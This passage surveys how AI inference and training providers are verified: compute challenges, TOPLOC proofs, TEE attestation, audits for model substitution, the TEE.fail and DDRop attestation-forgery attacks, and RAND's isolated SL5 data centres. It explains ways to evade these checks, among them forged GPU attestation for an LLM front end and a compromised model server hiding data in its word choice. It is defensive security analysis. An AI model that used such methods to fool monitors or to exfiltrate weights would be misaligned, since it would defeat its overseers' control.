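Each matrix takes up about 537 megabytes, so sending both over a 1-gigabit connection would take nearly nine seconds and ruin the measurement. The verifier can instead send a short random seed from which the machine generates both matrices. The machine then hashes the rows of its result into a Merkle tree and returns only the root, which ends the timing. The verifier asks for a few randomly chosen rows and compares them with its own calculation, allowing for small rounding differences. Calculating one row takes 1/16,384 of the work of the full calculation. If the machine had skipped a tenth of the rows, a check of 20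 rows would miss this about 12% of the time.

The network adds more delay than the calculation. With a round trip of 40 milliseconds, the H100's reply arrives after 49 milliseconds and the A100's after 68. If the delay varies by 20 milliseconds between attempts, the verifier can't reliably tell them apart. A longer challenge solves this, such as a thousand multiplications that each multiply the previous result by a new random matrix. The H100 then needs about 9 seconds and the A100 about 28. Real GPUs don't reach their peak rates, but an H100 would have to run at less than a third of its peak to take as long as an A100 running at its own peak.

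A longer challenge also makes outsourcing easier. A supplier with only a laptop can forward the seed to an H100 rented elsewhere, and the extra 40 milliseconds go unnoticed in a nine-second reply. Four A100s can pass as one H100 by each taking a quarter of the rows and finishing in about 7 seconds. One H100 can also answer for ten registered machines if the verifier tests them at different times. Testing all of a supplier's machines at once prevents this, but the verifier has to know which accounts belong to the same supplier, and a Sybil attacker hides that information.

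A fast, correct answer thus shows that the account could reach a certain amount of computing power at that moment. It doesn't show where the GPU is, or that the same GPU will run the customer's job. It also isn't evidence that the data will stay confidential or that the software does what the owner claims, since the owner of an H100 can copy every prompt to disk without slowing its matrix multiplication.

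### Checking the work in INTELLECT-2

A project that doesn't need secrecy can worry less about the machine and check what it produces. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect, a company that develops decentralised training, used strangers' GPUs to train a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Contributors ran the model on mathematics and coding problems and sent back its attempts. Prime Intellect updated the weights on its own trusted cluster, so a bad contributor could supply false attempts but couldn't write to the weights directly.

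Machines were admitted with few checks. The contributor installed software that detected the machine's GPU, memory and storage, checked them for compatibility and uploaded the description to a directory. The machine also registered on a shared ledger. A central coordinator found it in the directory and sent it a signed invitation. After that, the machine sent heartbeats and received work in reply. The hardware description came from the contributor's own machine, much like io.net's early records. A false description did less harm here, because a machine that couldn't run the model couldn't produce acceptable work.

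Contributors also downloaded the weights, about 62 gigabytes for each new version, and checked the hash of each download. Prime Intellect planned to publish the model, so it did not need key release to protect the weights.

The main check on the work was TOPLOC, a method Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) designed to show which model produced a text. An ordinary hash of the model's internal numbers won't work, because different GPUs add numbers in different orders and round them differently, so two honest machines would get different hashes. Ong and colleagues found that rounding mostly disturbs small values and leaves the largest ones nearly unchanged, so TOPLOC relies on the largest values.

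1. After every 32 tokens, the contributor's machine takes the model's last hidden state, the list of numbers from which it chooses the next token, and finds the 128 largest values and their positions.
2. It encodes them as a polynomial that passes through all 128 points. The coefficients take 256 bytes, and two more bytes hold a number needed for decoding. Storing all the hidden states for 32 tokens of the smallest model they tested would take 262 kilobytes.
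3. A validator with the same weights runs the finished text through the model. It already has every token and can process them all at once, which is up to 100 times faster than generating them one by one.
4. The validator compares its own 128 values with the ones in the proof. A computer stores each value as an exponent, which gives the rough size, and a mantissa, which gives the digits. The proof fails if more than 38 exponents differ or if the mantissas differ too much.

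In the tests, honest machines with different GPUs and software never had more than 28 mismatched exponents out of 128. A hidden instruction to praise tacos in every answer produced at least 67, and a different model at least 125. With the threshold of 38, the measured rates of false alarms and missed cheating were both 0%. But Ong and colleagues chose the threshold using error statistics from their own experiments, which covered a handful of models and a few kinds of tampering. The margin was wide in those cases, but the results can't be used to estimate the error rate against someone trying to beat the test.

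*TOPLOC* lists several ways a provider might evade its check. Very small prompt changes and slight additional training are hard to detect. Running the model in 8-bit arithmetic instead of 16-bit, a common way to save money, leaves only a small margin for detection, and the validator may need to use the same hardware setup and software to catch it. *INTELLECT-2* claims more confidently that TOPLOC reliably detects quantised models, meaning models with their numbers stored in fewer bits. For 8-bit models, it seems safer to rely on the original paper's more cautious assessment.

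The most serious gap is that a cheat can generate the text with a small model, then run the finished text through the large one once, as the validator does, to get a valid proof. Prime Intellect added a check for this in INTELLECT-2. A model usually assigns high probability to tokens it generates itself. Text from a smaller model contains many tokens to which the large model assigns very low probability, so the probabilities form a second cluster near zero, which the validator checks for.

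To stop contributors from cutting answers short, the validator also requires each answer either to reach the maximum length or to end with a stop token that the model gave a probability above 0.1. A formula based on the machine's address and the training step determines the problems, so contributors can't pick easy ones. Producing the proofs slowed contributors by about 1%. The validators checked random samples and usually finished within a minute. If a file failed, Prime Intellect expelled the machine and confiscated its deposit.

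These checks protect the training data from bad work. A contributor who does the work correctly could still copy everything that passes through the machine, which is harmless for public maths problems but unacceptable for customers' prompts.

### Why Chutes moved to TEEs

Chutes, another network of independently owned GPUs, runs customers' workloads, so it must prevent the GPU owners, whom it calls miners, from accessing customers' data. In *I built an open-source TEE stack for confidential GPU compute*, Agar describes spending nine months moving the network towards confidential virtual machines on Intel TDX, with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential computing mode. Existing miners could switch gradually, and the older checks kept running alongside the new ones.

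A Chutes server must pass attestation at three stages. At boot, its start-up code must send evidence to Chutes before receiving the passphrase for the server's encrypted disk. The server must pass again when the miner adds it to the network. Each workload must then show that it is running in the intended virtual machine with the intended GPUs. Miners can't open a shell in a workload, and the server accepts only software images that Chutes has signed.

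Each server is also its own small Kubernetes cluster. Agar rejected a single large cluster because one compromised machine might reach workloads on the others, which is too great a risk when strangers own the machines. Standard tools for coordinating separate clusters required administrator access to each one, so Chutes wrote its own tool with much narrower permissions.

Agar warns that some competitors' "TEE" services attest only the CPU and leave the GPU unprotected. He also says fairly openly that Chutes' customers still have to trust Chutes, as well as Intel and NVIDIA. Chutes publishes its source code and accepted measurements. Like Apple, it doesn't offer reproducible builds, but Chutes is working on them. It also plans to give each virtual machine its own disk key, which suggests that machines currently share one.

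As with the bank that hosts a developer's weights, the likeliest attacker is the hardware's owner, against whom these protections are weakest.

### Testing a model from the outside

Most people who buy access to a model send prompts to a web address, sometimes a reseller's, and never see a list of machines. The connection uses TLS, the encryption behind the padlock in a browser. TLS proves that the other end holds a key certified for that domain name. It doesn't identify the model or the machine running it, and the encryption often ends at a load balancer. The response may include the model's name, but the provider can put any name there.

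A provider can save money by serving a smaller model than the customer paid for. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls this model substitution and studies ways to hide it. The provider might serve a quantised copy, swap models for only a random share of requests, or recognise test questions and answer those with the genuine model. The customer can use TOPLOC only with the provider's cooperation and a copy of the weights, so outside auditors compare answers instead.

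*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests endpoints with factual questions near the limit of what a model can answer reliably, where each model has its own pattern of right answers and repeatable mistakes. The auditor first asks a trusted endpoint the questions several times to measure how much its answers vary, then checks whether the suspect endpoint's answers differ by more than that. In tests on 16 production endpoints, the method caught all 155 substitutions that would make economic sense for a dishonest provider and wrongly rejected none of the 16 honest controls. When a simulated provider used a substitute model for only 15% of requests, the audit caught it 95% of the time. After the initial calibration, an audit of GPT-6 Astra, one of the most expensive models, cost about $0.67.

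Fang and colleagues then audited 28 endpoints on six platforms and found seven inconsistent with their references. That is worrying, but it doesn't prove that all seven were fraudulent. The test raised no false alarms in 16 controls, but the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 17% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range), which would produce nearly five false alarms in 28 audits. An endpoint can also differ from its reference for a reason other than substitution, such as an undisclosed system prompt.

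Quantised copies are harder to catch because they have nearly the same knowledge. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates how many questions an audit needs:

`questions = ln(1/δ) / (ε × q)`

Here ε is the share of requests that the provider swaps, q is the chance that a swapped answer is recognisable, and δ is the acceptable chance of missing the swap. If the provider swaps 10% of requests, a fifth of the swapped answers are recognisable, and the auditor accepts a 5% chance of missing the swap, the audit needs about 150 questions. If the provider swaps only 1% of requests, it needs about 1,500. In small-model tests, whether a 4-bit copy differed visibly from the 16-bit original depended on the model and the question. Two runs of the same 16-bit model differed on at most 3% of questions, so the differences found with the better questions were real.

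The evidence on detecting partial and quantised substitution is mixed. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) cites an earlier study that found output checks unreliable against both. Newer methods do better, at least in their developers' tests. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tries to estimate the share of requests a provider sends to a substitute model, not just whether substitution occurs. Its main benchmark covers 16 models from ten families.

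All these audits need a trustworthy reference endpoint and test questions that the provider can't recognise. They also don't check the machine itself, so a provider that serves the right model would pass even if it sold users' prompts.

### Attestation for paying customers

Some providers let customers check the machine before sending a prompt, much as Apple's devices check PCC nodes. *Remote Attestation*, from the AI developer Cohere, describes this for the company's Model Vault Encrypted service. The customer runs a small proxy program that checks the evidence and encrypts the prompts.

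On servers with AMD processors, the proxy sends a nonce, checks the CPU evidence itself and sends the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's verifier. On Intel servers, it checks a token that expires after a few minutes, issued by Intel's attestation service. Either way, the proxy encrypts each prompt to a key that only an attested virtual machine holds, so Cohere's load balancer can forward the prompt but can't read it. Cohere also says its code is open source and its builds are reproducible.

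Prem, a company that sells confidential inference, also has customers run the verifier themselves. Besides the usual checks on the evidence, its software links the GPU evidence to the CPU report and rejects duplicate GPUs. A successful result stays valid for 30 seconds for the same customer and model. However, GPU evidence is optional in Prem's format, so a customer should confirm that the policy for their model requires it. One setting turns attestation off completely, and a developer who used it while testing could easily forget to turn attestation back on.

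Attestation is much stronger evidence of who can read the prompts than an audit is. It establishes which model is answering only if the measured software also checks the weights it loads. If the software doesn't, a customer may want an audit as well.

### An attested gateway in front of an unknown machine

A customer also has to check which machine the evidence covers. For example, a reseller might run a gateway inside a TEE and forward each request to whichever GPU company is cheapest that hour. The customer's software confirms that the gateway has genuine hardware and runs approved code, then encrypts the prompt to the gateway's key. The gateway decrypts the prompt and sends it over an ordinary TLS connection to a GPU server with no TEE, where an administrator can read it even though the evidence was accurate and every check passed.

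There are two ways to close this gap. The gateway's code can verify each GPU server's attestation before forwarding anything to it. The gateway's measurement then covers this check, but somebody has to read the code to confirm that the check is there. Alternatively, the customer can encrypt the prompt to a key that only the machine running the model holds, as in Cohere's design, so the customer doesn't have to trust the gateway.

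Prem's gateway checks the customer's account and chooses a route while the content is encrypted. The customer's software attaches a session number from the attestation, so Prem can link the request to the attested machines. Prem warns in its documentation that this doesn't prove every detail of how it schedules requests or balances load behind the gateway. Customers of any such service should therefore find out which machine holds the private key that decrypts the prompt, and check that the CPU and GPU evidence came from that machine.

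## What the TEE.fail attacks showed about forged attestations

Every attestation is signed, and the verifier assumes that the signing key has never left the chip. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix announced that they had extracted such keys from fully updated Intel servers, in an attack they called TEE.fail. Anyone who holds one of these keys can forge an attestation report on an ordinary computer, and a verifier will accept it as coming from a protected one.

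The attacker needs control of the host's operating system and brief physical access to install an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. An outsider would struggle to get both, but the server's owner already has them.

In 2020, *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues, showed that an observer could learn secrets from the pattern of a program's memory accesses. Companies that relied on TEEs used to argue that such attacks needed a laboratory and expensive equipment. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, cites a cost of around $170,000 for that kind of equipment and reports spending less than $1,000 on its own, which was mostly second-hand. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, reports that one version fits in a briefcase and can be removed afterwards.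 He describes it as a three-minute attack, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a survey by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, gives about 15 minutes.

### WireTap and Battering RAM

TEE.fail followed two attacks on servers with DDR4, the older generation of server memory. Both became public at the end of September 2025.

WireTap also came from Georgia Tech and Purdue. Its interposer reads the traffic between the processor and the memory without altering it. The team used it to extract an attestation key for SGX, Intel's older TEE, which protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. The key let them pose as genuine SGX hardware while running code without SGX's protection (The Hacker News, 2025).

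Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, interferes with memory traffic using a device that KU Leuven says costs under 50 euros. The device behaves normally during the server's start-up checks, then redirects protected addresses. According to The Hacker News (2025), this allows an attacker to corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents. The attack works against both SGX and SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines, despite the software fixes Intel and AMD had already released for BadRAM, a similar attack from 2024.

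Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes both September attacks as specific to its third-generation Xeon processors. The TEE.fail attack was the first of these attacks to work on DDR5 memory, which newer servers use, including the ones that run TDX, so upgrading does not necessarily solve the problem. Chuang and colleagues tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 systems, and Intel lists its fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected too.

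On Intel's systems, TEE.fail recovered the key that certifies a processor's attestation keys. On AMD's, it recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, running inside a confidential virtual machine. The AMD attack breaks the virtual machine's confidentiality, but OpenSSL's keys don't sign AMD's attestation reports, so TEE.fail demonstrated forged attestation only for Intel.

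### Equal data gives equal ciphertext

All three attacks exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. The processor combines a secret key with the data and the address at which it stores them:

`ciphertext = E(key, address, data)`

Nothing in this formula changes over time, so if a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears in memory both times. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption.

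For example, suppose a memory location holds either "yes" or "no", and someone watching the encrypted traffic sees the ciphertexts A, B, A, A, B. The observer can't decrypt them but knows that the first, third and fourth values were equal. If the observer learns from another source that the first value was "yes", they know all five. Real data are more varied, but cryptographic programs repeat many operations whose intermediate values depend on a secret key. With enough repetitions, the pattern can reveal the key.

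Two existing defences didn't prevent the attack. The OpenSSL code that the team attacked takes the same time whatever the secret is, which protects against timing attacks but not against an attacker who can see the ciphertexts. AMD's ciphertext hiding stops the host's software from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory, but it doesn't hide the electrical signals that the interposer reads.

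The usual remedy is to include a value that changes with every write:

`ciphertext = E(key, address, counter, data)`

Identical data then look different each time they are written. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that Intel's original SGX for consumer processors varied the encryption on every write and resisted this kind of attack. But it protected only a few hundred megabytes, and a server may need to encrypt a terabyte or more. In a simple design with an 8-byte counter for each 64-byte piece of memory, the counters for one terabyte would take 125 gigabytes. The processor would also have to protect the counters from tampering, which would add memory accesses to many reads and writes. Intel told Goodin that fuller protection would significantly raise the total cost of owning a server.

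Server memory encryption also gives weaker protection against changes. Integrity means the processor can detect data that someone else has altered, and freshness means it can tell the latest data from an older copy. The WireTap team described its attack and Battering RAM as complementary, because WireTap mainly breaks confidentiality and Battering RAM mainly breaks integrity.

### What a stolen key can sign

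On an Intel server, Intel issues a certificate for a key specific to the processor, that key certifies an attestation key, and the attestation key signs quotes. Chuang and colleagues extracted the processor's key from a machine that Intel's service rated "UpToDate", its highest level of trust. They could then certify attestation keys they had created and use them to sign any quote they wanted.

According to the Ritual employee's survey, the team produced a quote with nonsensical measurements that still received the top rating. A policy that compared those measurements with reference values would have rejected it. But a forger can copy the approved measurements, which are readily available if the provider publishes them for transparency.

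The forger can also defeat the checks that reject old or relayed evidence. A nonce only has to appear in the quote, so the forger includes it. A verifier that encrypts its reply to a public key in the quote will encrypt it to the forger's key. If the verifier holds a key to model weights, it will release that key to an unprotected machine.

A valid signature therefore shows that someone used the key, but not that the key was still inside the processor. The verifier infers that from the processor's design, and the inference fails once an attacker can open the server. An attacker can use one stolen key to forge attestations for any number of machines, including machines with no Intel processor.

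The researchers tested the consequences on copies of real deployments, separate from the live networks. Chuang and colleagues describe three.

| Deployment | Purpose of the TEE | What the researchers could do |
|---|---|---|
| BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions | Keeps operators from reading or exploiting pending transactions | Obtain configuration secrets and profit by trading ahead of users |
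| dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running containers in TDX | Protects applications from the server's owner | Pass attestation while the applications ran unprotected |
| Secret, a blockchain with confidential contracts | Protects a master key that all validators share | Recover the master key |

To attack Secret, the team extracted a private key directly from Secret's protected program and used it to get the master key. The attack involved no forged attestation, so better protection for Intel's attestation keys alone would not have stopped it.

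In October 2025, The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail in a real attack. A successful attack might be hard to notice, since the forged quote looks normal and the attacker can remove the interposer.

### Passing with somebody else's GPU

The dstack tests matter most for AI because they included a front end for a large language model. The front end passed NVIDIA's attestation even though neither the CPU nor a GPU was protecting the workload.

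An NVIDIA attestation report doesn't identify the virtual machine the GPU is serving, so the verifier relies on the CPU's quote to show that approved software requested the report from the attached GPU.

A forged quote removes that assurance. An attacker can pass off other software as the approved software, send the nonce to a genuine GPU in another computer, and present that GPU's report as if it came from the machine running the attacker's software. The report is fresh and NVIDIA's signature on it is valid, but it describes a GPU that never handles the customer's data. The researchers didn't have to extract a key from any GPU, and Goodin quotes them as saying they didn't even own a GPU.

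Putting a hash of the GPU report in the CPU quote doesn't prevent this, because the forger writes the quote and can include the right hash. Even if the GPU report had included its virtual machine's identity, the attacker would only have had to supply a real GPU, and the user's prompts would still pass through an unprotected virtual machine. A verifier could keep a list of which GPUs belong in which servers, but it would then depend on that list as well as on attestation.

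NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls, together with controls such as those in Intel TDX, reduce the risk to GPUs. Against this attack, most of that reduction has to come from the physical controls, because TEE.fail broke TDX.

The connection between a client and an attested server has a similar gap. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which adds attestation to a TLS connection. The researchers examined seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection. None stopped an attacker from diverting a client to a compromised machine that the client then accepted as a verified, legitimate one. Affected systems include the one Meta uses for AI features in WhatsApp. The usual defence against relayed evidence is to include a public key in the quote, but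 this is harder to do safely than it looks.

### Outside the threat model

Intel said that TEE.fail didn't change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. It had taken the same position on WireTap and Battering RAM, and declined to issue a CVE (the standard identifier for a security flaw) for either. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also says that AMD plans no mitigation because such attacks are out of scope.

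The vendors claim protection against some physical attacks. AMD told Goodin that SEV-SNP can mitigate offline attacks on memory, such as attacks on modules stolen from a server. It doesn't cover interference with memory while the virtual machine is running. This distinction is reasonable and appears in the vendors' technical documents, but a customer could easily miss it.

Many companies that sell or use TEEs have promised more. Goodin quotes NVIDIA's claim of protection from "anyone with physical access to the servers" and a similar statement from Meta. Signal, which makes a private messaging app, told users that its use of SGX kept encryption keys from the server's owners. Anthropic wrote that the enclave in a possible design for confidential chats "includes protections against physical attacks". This is true of stolen memory modules but misleading to a reader who takes it to cover interposers.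 Goodin counted more than a dozen other organisations with confusing, misleading or false assurances. Some of the companies he names have extra defences. Meta said its WhatsApp system would stop a TEE.fail attacker from impersonating its servers, though it didn't dispute that the attack could extract secrets.

A TEE is still valuable to a company that rents a confidential virtual machine from a large cloud provider and worries about hacked host software or a dishonest remote administrator, because neither can reach the memory modules. The exclusion of physical attacks matters most where the machine's owner is the most likely attacker, as with weights in a bank's own data centre or prompts on a stranger's GPU server. HD Moore, a security researcher, told Goodin he was surprised that Intel and AMD would put physical access out of scope "when it's the entire point".

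### The attacks of 2026

The TEE.fail and Battering RAM papers have since appeared at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, according to the references in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026). The hardware weakness remains, and other researchers have found more ways to exploit it.

In September 2026, a team from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed the DDRop attack. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer that drops some writes to memory. The processor later reads the old contents and cannot detect that they are out of date. Earlier DDR5 interposers needed bulky equipment and slowed the memory down, which made them easier to notice, but this one is compact and runs at full speed. On Intel TDX, the team put a confidential virtual machine into debug mode and forged attestation reports.

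SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the attack costs under $200 and has a more limited effect on AMD's SEV-SNP. A simple software patch isn't feasible, and both companies again said the attack falls outside their threat models.

Forging attestations doesn't always require physical access, though. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes an attack that ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026. A cloud host with malicious start-up firmware could read a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge AMD attestation reports. AMD's threat model treats that firmware as untrusted, so AMD assigned the flaw a CVE and released firmware updates.

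*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports another software-only attack, on EPYC Milan, an older AMD server processor. The attack extracted the secret seed from which the processor derives a separate attestation key for each firmware version. Anyone who has the seed can presumably calculate the keys for newer versions too, in which case installing an update would not restore trust in the processor.

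| Attack | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Physical, DDR4 | Extracted an SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical, DDR4 | Bypassed memory protection in SGX and SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical, DDR5 | Forged SGX and TDX attestation; extracted other keys from SEV-SNP |
| Fabricked (2026) | Host software and firmware | Forged SEV-SNP attestation |
| EPYC Milan attack (2026) | Software | Extracted the seed of an SEV-SNP attestation key |
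| DDRop (2026) | Physical, DDR5 | Forged TDX attestation |

### Revocation and stronger encryption

Intel can revoke a processor's certificate if it learns that someone has stolen the processor's key. It may never find out, because a forged quote has the same valid signatures as a genuine one. Suppose an attacker steals a key on 1 March and investigators discover the theft on 1 June. If Intel revokes the certificate that day, a verifier that refreshes its revocation data every 30 days could accept forgeries until 1 July, four months after the theft.

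Revocation works better for flaws like Fabricked, because the vendor fixes the firmware and verifiers stop accepting the old version. With TEE.fail, replacing the keys doesn't remove the weakness, so an attacker who still has the server can extract the new keys. Intel told the researchers that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with a microcode update, the usual way to correct a processor after sale.

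Programmers can work around deterministic encryption by mixing a changing value into their data. Chuang and colleagues suggest storing a 64-bit counter next to each 64 bits of data, so that each encrypted block is different. This doubles the memory the data need, and it protects only programs rewritten to use it. A customer can't rewrite Intel's own attestation software this way.

Intel says the integrity protection on some of its recent processors can help against attacks like Battering RAM, which redirect one memory address to another. It makes no such claim for attacks that only observe memory traffic, such as WireTap and TEE.fail. Integrity protection also doesn't guarantee that the data in memory is current. If a write never reaches memory, the old data may still be there beside an old check value that matches it. A full fix needs encryption that changes with each write and a way to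 detect old data, which probably means new processors.

TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes AMD Versal chips with a layer of sensors that stops the chip from starting if somebody has tampered with it. Samples aren't due until the second half of 2027, and the announcement doesn't cover AMD's EPYC server processors. The sensors protect the chip itself, whereas these interposers attack the connection to its memory.

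### Proving which data centre a machine is in

If a server's design can't keep its owner out, the verifier needs to know who the owner is. A standard TDX quote doesn't identify the owner. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, anyone could download the virtual-machine firmware that Google publishes, run it at home and obtain a TDX quote that looks like one from Google's cloud.

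Data Center Execution Assurance, the method in *Proof of Cloud* for linking TPM and TDX evidence, relies on a TPM that the cloud provider has certified. Its main version is for rented physical servers, where the customer or another company may control all the host's software.

1. When the server starts, its processor records measurements of the hypervisor and of a virtual TPM in the physical TPM.
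2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those measurements match the approved state.
3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of that key in its TDX quote.
4. The verifier sends a nonce and checks both pieces of evidence, including the provider's certificate for the physical TPM. It also confirms that the hash is correct and that the two sets of boot measurements agree.

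The design is meant to stop an attacker from running the virtual machine at home and forwarding the TPM requests to an honest server in the cloud. The certificate identifies the machine, and the hash ties the virtual machine to its TPM. Matching measurements wouldn't be enough, because two servers with identical software produce identical values. The developers built a prototype on Google Cloud servers with TDX and found that the TPM steps added little delay. The protocol uses registers for measurements after launch, which AMD's SEV-SNP currently lacks.

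But the security proof assumes that nobody can forge the processor's signature. An attacker with a stolen Intel key could rent a server in the approved cloud and might be able to forge a TDX quote containing the hash of that server's TPM key. To rule this out, the verifier should also compare the processor's identity with a list of processors that the provider owns. The attacker can't change that identity, because it is tied to a certificate that Intel signed.

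Intel has designed such a statement of ownership, called Platform Ownership Endorsement. The operator signs the identifier of each processor it controls, and the verifier looks for that identifier in the quote. This is the more direct answer to TEE.fail, because the verifier would reject a quote signed with a key from a server the operator doesn't control. Data Center Execution Assurance adds a check on the host's software, which would matter if a provider's employee installed a malicious hypervisor. *TEE Anchor* proposes organisational endorsements that work across different kinds of TEE.

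A list of processors is safe to rely on only if nobody extracted a key before the provider received the server. Resetting the processor's identity when the server arrives makes any key stolen earlier useless, provided verifiers accept only the new identity.

The Ritual employee's survey found that Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds already sign a statement that a machine is theirs, while Google had no equivalent for ordinary TDX virtual machines but was reportedly working on one. The hardware ledger that Apple announced for its own service on Google Cloud serves a similar purpose for that fleet. Intel hadn't yet released the tools for its endorsement. An alliance also called Proof of Cloud sends people to confirm that a provider has particular processors in its possession. This helps when a provider won't sign anything, but visiting every processor is too slow for a large fleet.

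The networks that had accepted any machine with a valid quote now check who runs it. Secret stopped admitting new servers and kept a list of trusted ones, but later let servers on Microsoft's cloud join without individual approval. The survey found that every network that published a response to the attacks either already had such controls or added them.

All of these methods rely on the data centre to keep attackers away from the servers. *Proof of Cloud* argues that a cloud provider would lose more in reputation than it could gain by attacking its own customers' machines. That is a good argument about a company's management but a weaker one about a bribed technician. Goodin adds that it isn't clear whether a government could order a provider to attack its own servers in this way.

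## How far physical and administrative boundaries carry

An interposer attack fails if the attacker can't reach the memory slots, so operators with especially valuable models rely on walls, guards and disconnected networks as well as attestation. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026 by the US research organisation RAND, proposes data centres that rely on these barriers about as heavily as possible. They would run models trained elsewhere and be designed to withstand the most advanced state attackers, a goal RAND calls Security Level 5.

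### Security Level 5

The term comes from a scale that RAND (2024) drew up after interviewing security and AI experts. Each level is defined by the attackers a system can probably stop, and includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Some of the measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights stored only on servers, keys in a key management system |
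| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Restricted software interfaces to the weights, 802.1X, comparison of machines with an approved configuration |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level groups | Confidential computing "when available", hardware limits on output rate |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

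A system at SL5, the top level, is cautiously defined as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of these operations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) puts their scale at the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. This draft standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI developers and wants those developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

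In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that it was infeasible to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf products. RAND now says that its secure data centres can be built with proven technologies. The two statements are compatible because the new design gives up the internet connection and a good deal of convenience. But RAND also recommends that interested parties start detailed design and prototyping, so its confidence rests on the maturity of the parts rather than on experience with a finished building.

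### Getting prompts in and answers out

RAND's design divides the facility into strict partitions. One-way links called data diodes connect them, and formally verified protocols govern what may cross.

A typical data diode is an optical fibre with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so nothing can travel back, whatever software either computer runs. A firewall can also block one direction, but an administrator or an intruder can change its settings.

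The sender also gets no acknowledgement and can't learn that a packet went missing. If a prompt fills 100 packets and the link loses one packet in a thousand, the chance that the whole prompt arrives is:

`0.999^100 ≈ 90%`

Sending every packet twice raises the share of packets that arrive to about 99.99%, if losses are independent. Ordinary internet protocols rely on replies, so engineers have to replace those protocols at each crossing.

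Inference needs traffic in both directions, but a single data diode allows only one. A simple facility might use two diodes and three partitions, for intake, the model and release. This example illustrates the principle and is not RAND's detailed layout.

1. Staff bring the encrypted weights into the building on a storage device. The model partition checks the developer's signature and decrypts them. No approved procedure takes them out again.
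2. A prompt reaches the intake partition, which checks its length and format and sends it through the first diode to the model.
3. The model's answer passes through the second diode to the release partition, which checks it and forwards it to the user.

The second diode keeps an attacker from sending commands back in by the exit. It doesn't keep the weights in, because a fibre carries weights as readily as answers. That job falls to the checks on what may leave and to a limit on how fast it may leave. Suppose the facility sends 25 answers a second, each of about 4 kilobytes, and the hardware of the outgoing link can't go any faster. Copying 400 gigabytes of weights would take:

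`400 GB / 100 kB per second = 4,000,000 seconds ≈ 46 days`

The copy would take a few minutes over a fast network link, but 46 days over the link that carries answers to users, even at full capacity. No user would receive an answer during those 46 days, so somebody would notice. An attacker who used only a tenth of that capacity to stay hidden would need more than a year.

Some of the experts RAND interviewed in 2024 thought rate limits were extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. Data volumes suggest that the limits are useful for a service that returns text to a modest number of users, but much less so for one that returns video or serves millions, because its normal traffic would already be large enough to hide a copy of the weights. Rate limits also do little to protect small secrets such as a 256-bit decryption key, which is 32 bytes long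 and fits inside a single answer.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design meets its specification for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. It suits the checks at a diode because those can be small. For example, an engineer might prove that the release partition forwards at most one message per prompt, and that each message has a fixed length and contains only permitted characters. A compromised model server could obey all three rules and still hide data in its choice of words. The proof also covers only the modelled design, so somebody has to confirm that the installed chip matches it. RAND's "concept-to-circuit" method, which favours minimal, purpose-built features, should make both the proof and the chip check easier.

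### What the operator gives up

RAND says that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a set of slides from March, shows how such constraints can arise. Comer works at RAND. The slides don't mention the August proposal, but their conclusions match it closely. The team listed the steps a data centre needs, removed every step and feature it could, and then defined how the rest must behave. The result was a service that runs intermittently and tolerates delay, has fixed software and no networking, accepts few physical inputs and keeps almost nobody on site. Comer and Young compare it to a factory. They see limited benefit in the usual approach of starting with a general-purpose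 data centre and adding controls.

Keeping the software fixed between approved deliveries removes the update channel, which is one of the easier ways for an attacker to get in. However, any flaw in the serving program then stays until the next delivery. That would be alarming in an ordinary data centre, but here an attacker has to reach the flaw through the prompt checks and then get something useful out, so leaving it unpatched for a few weeks may be reasonable. Users would also wait longer for a better model.

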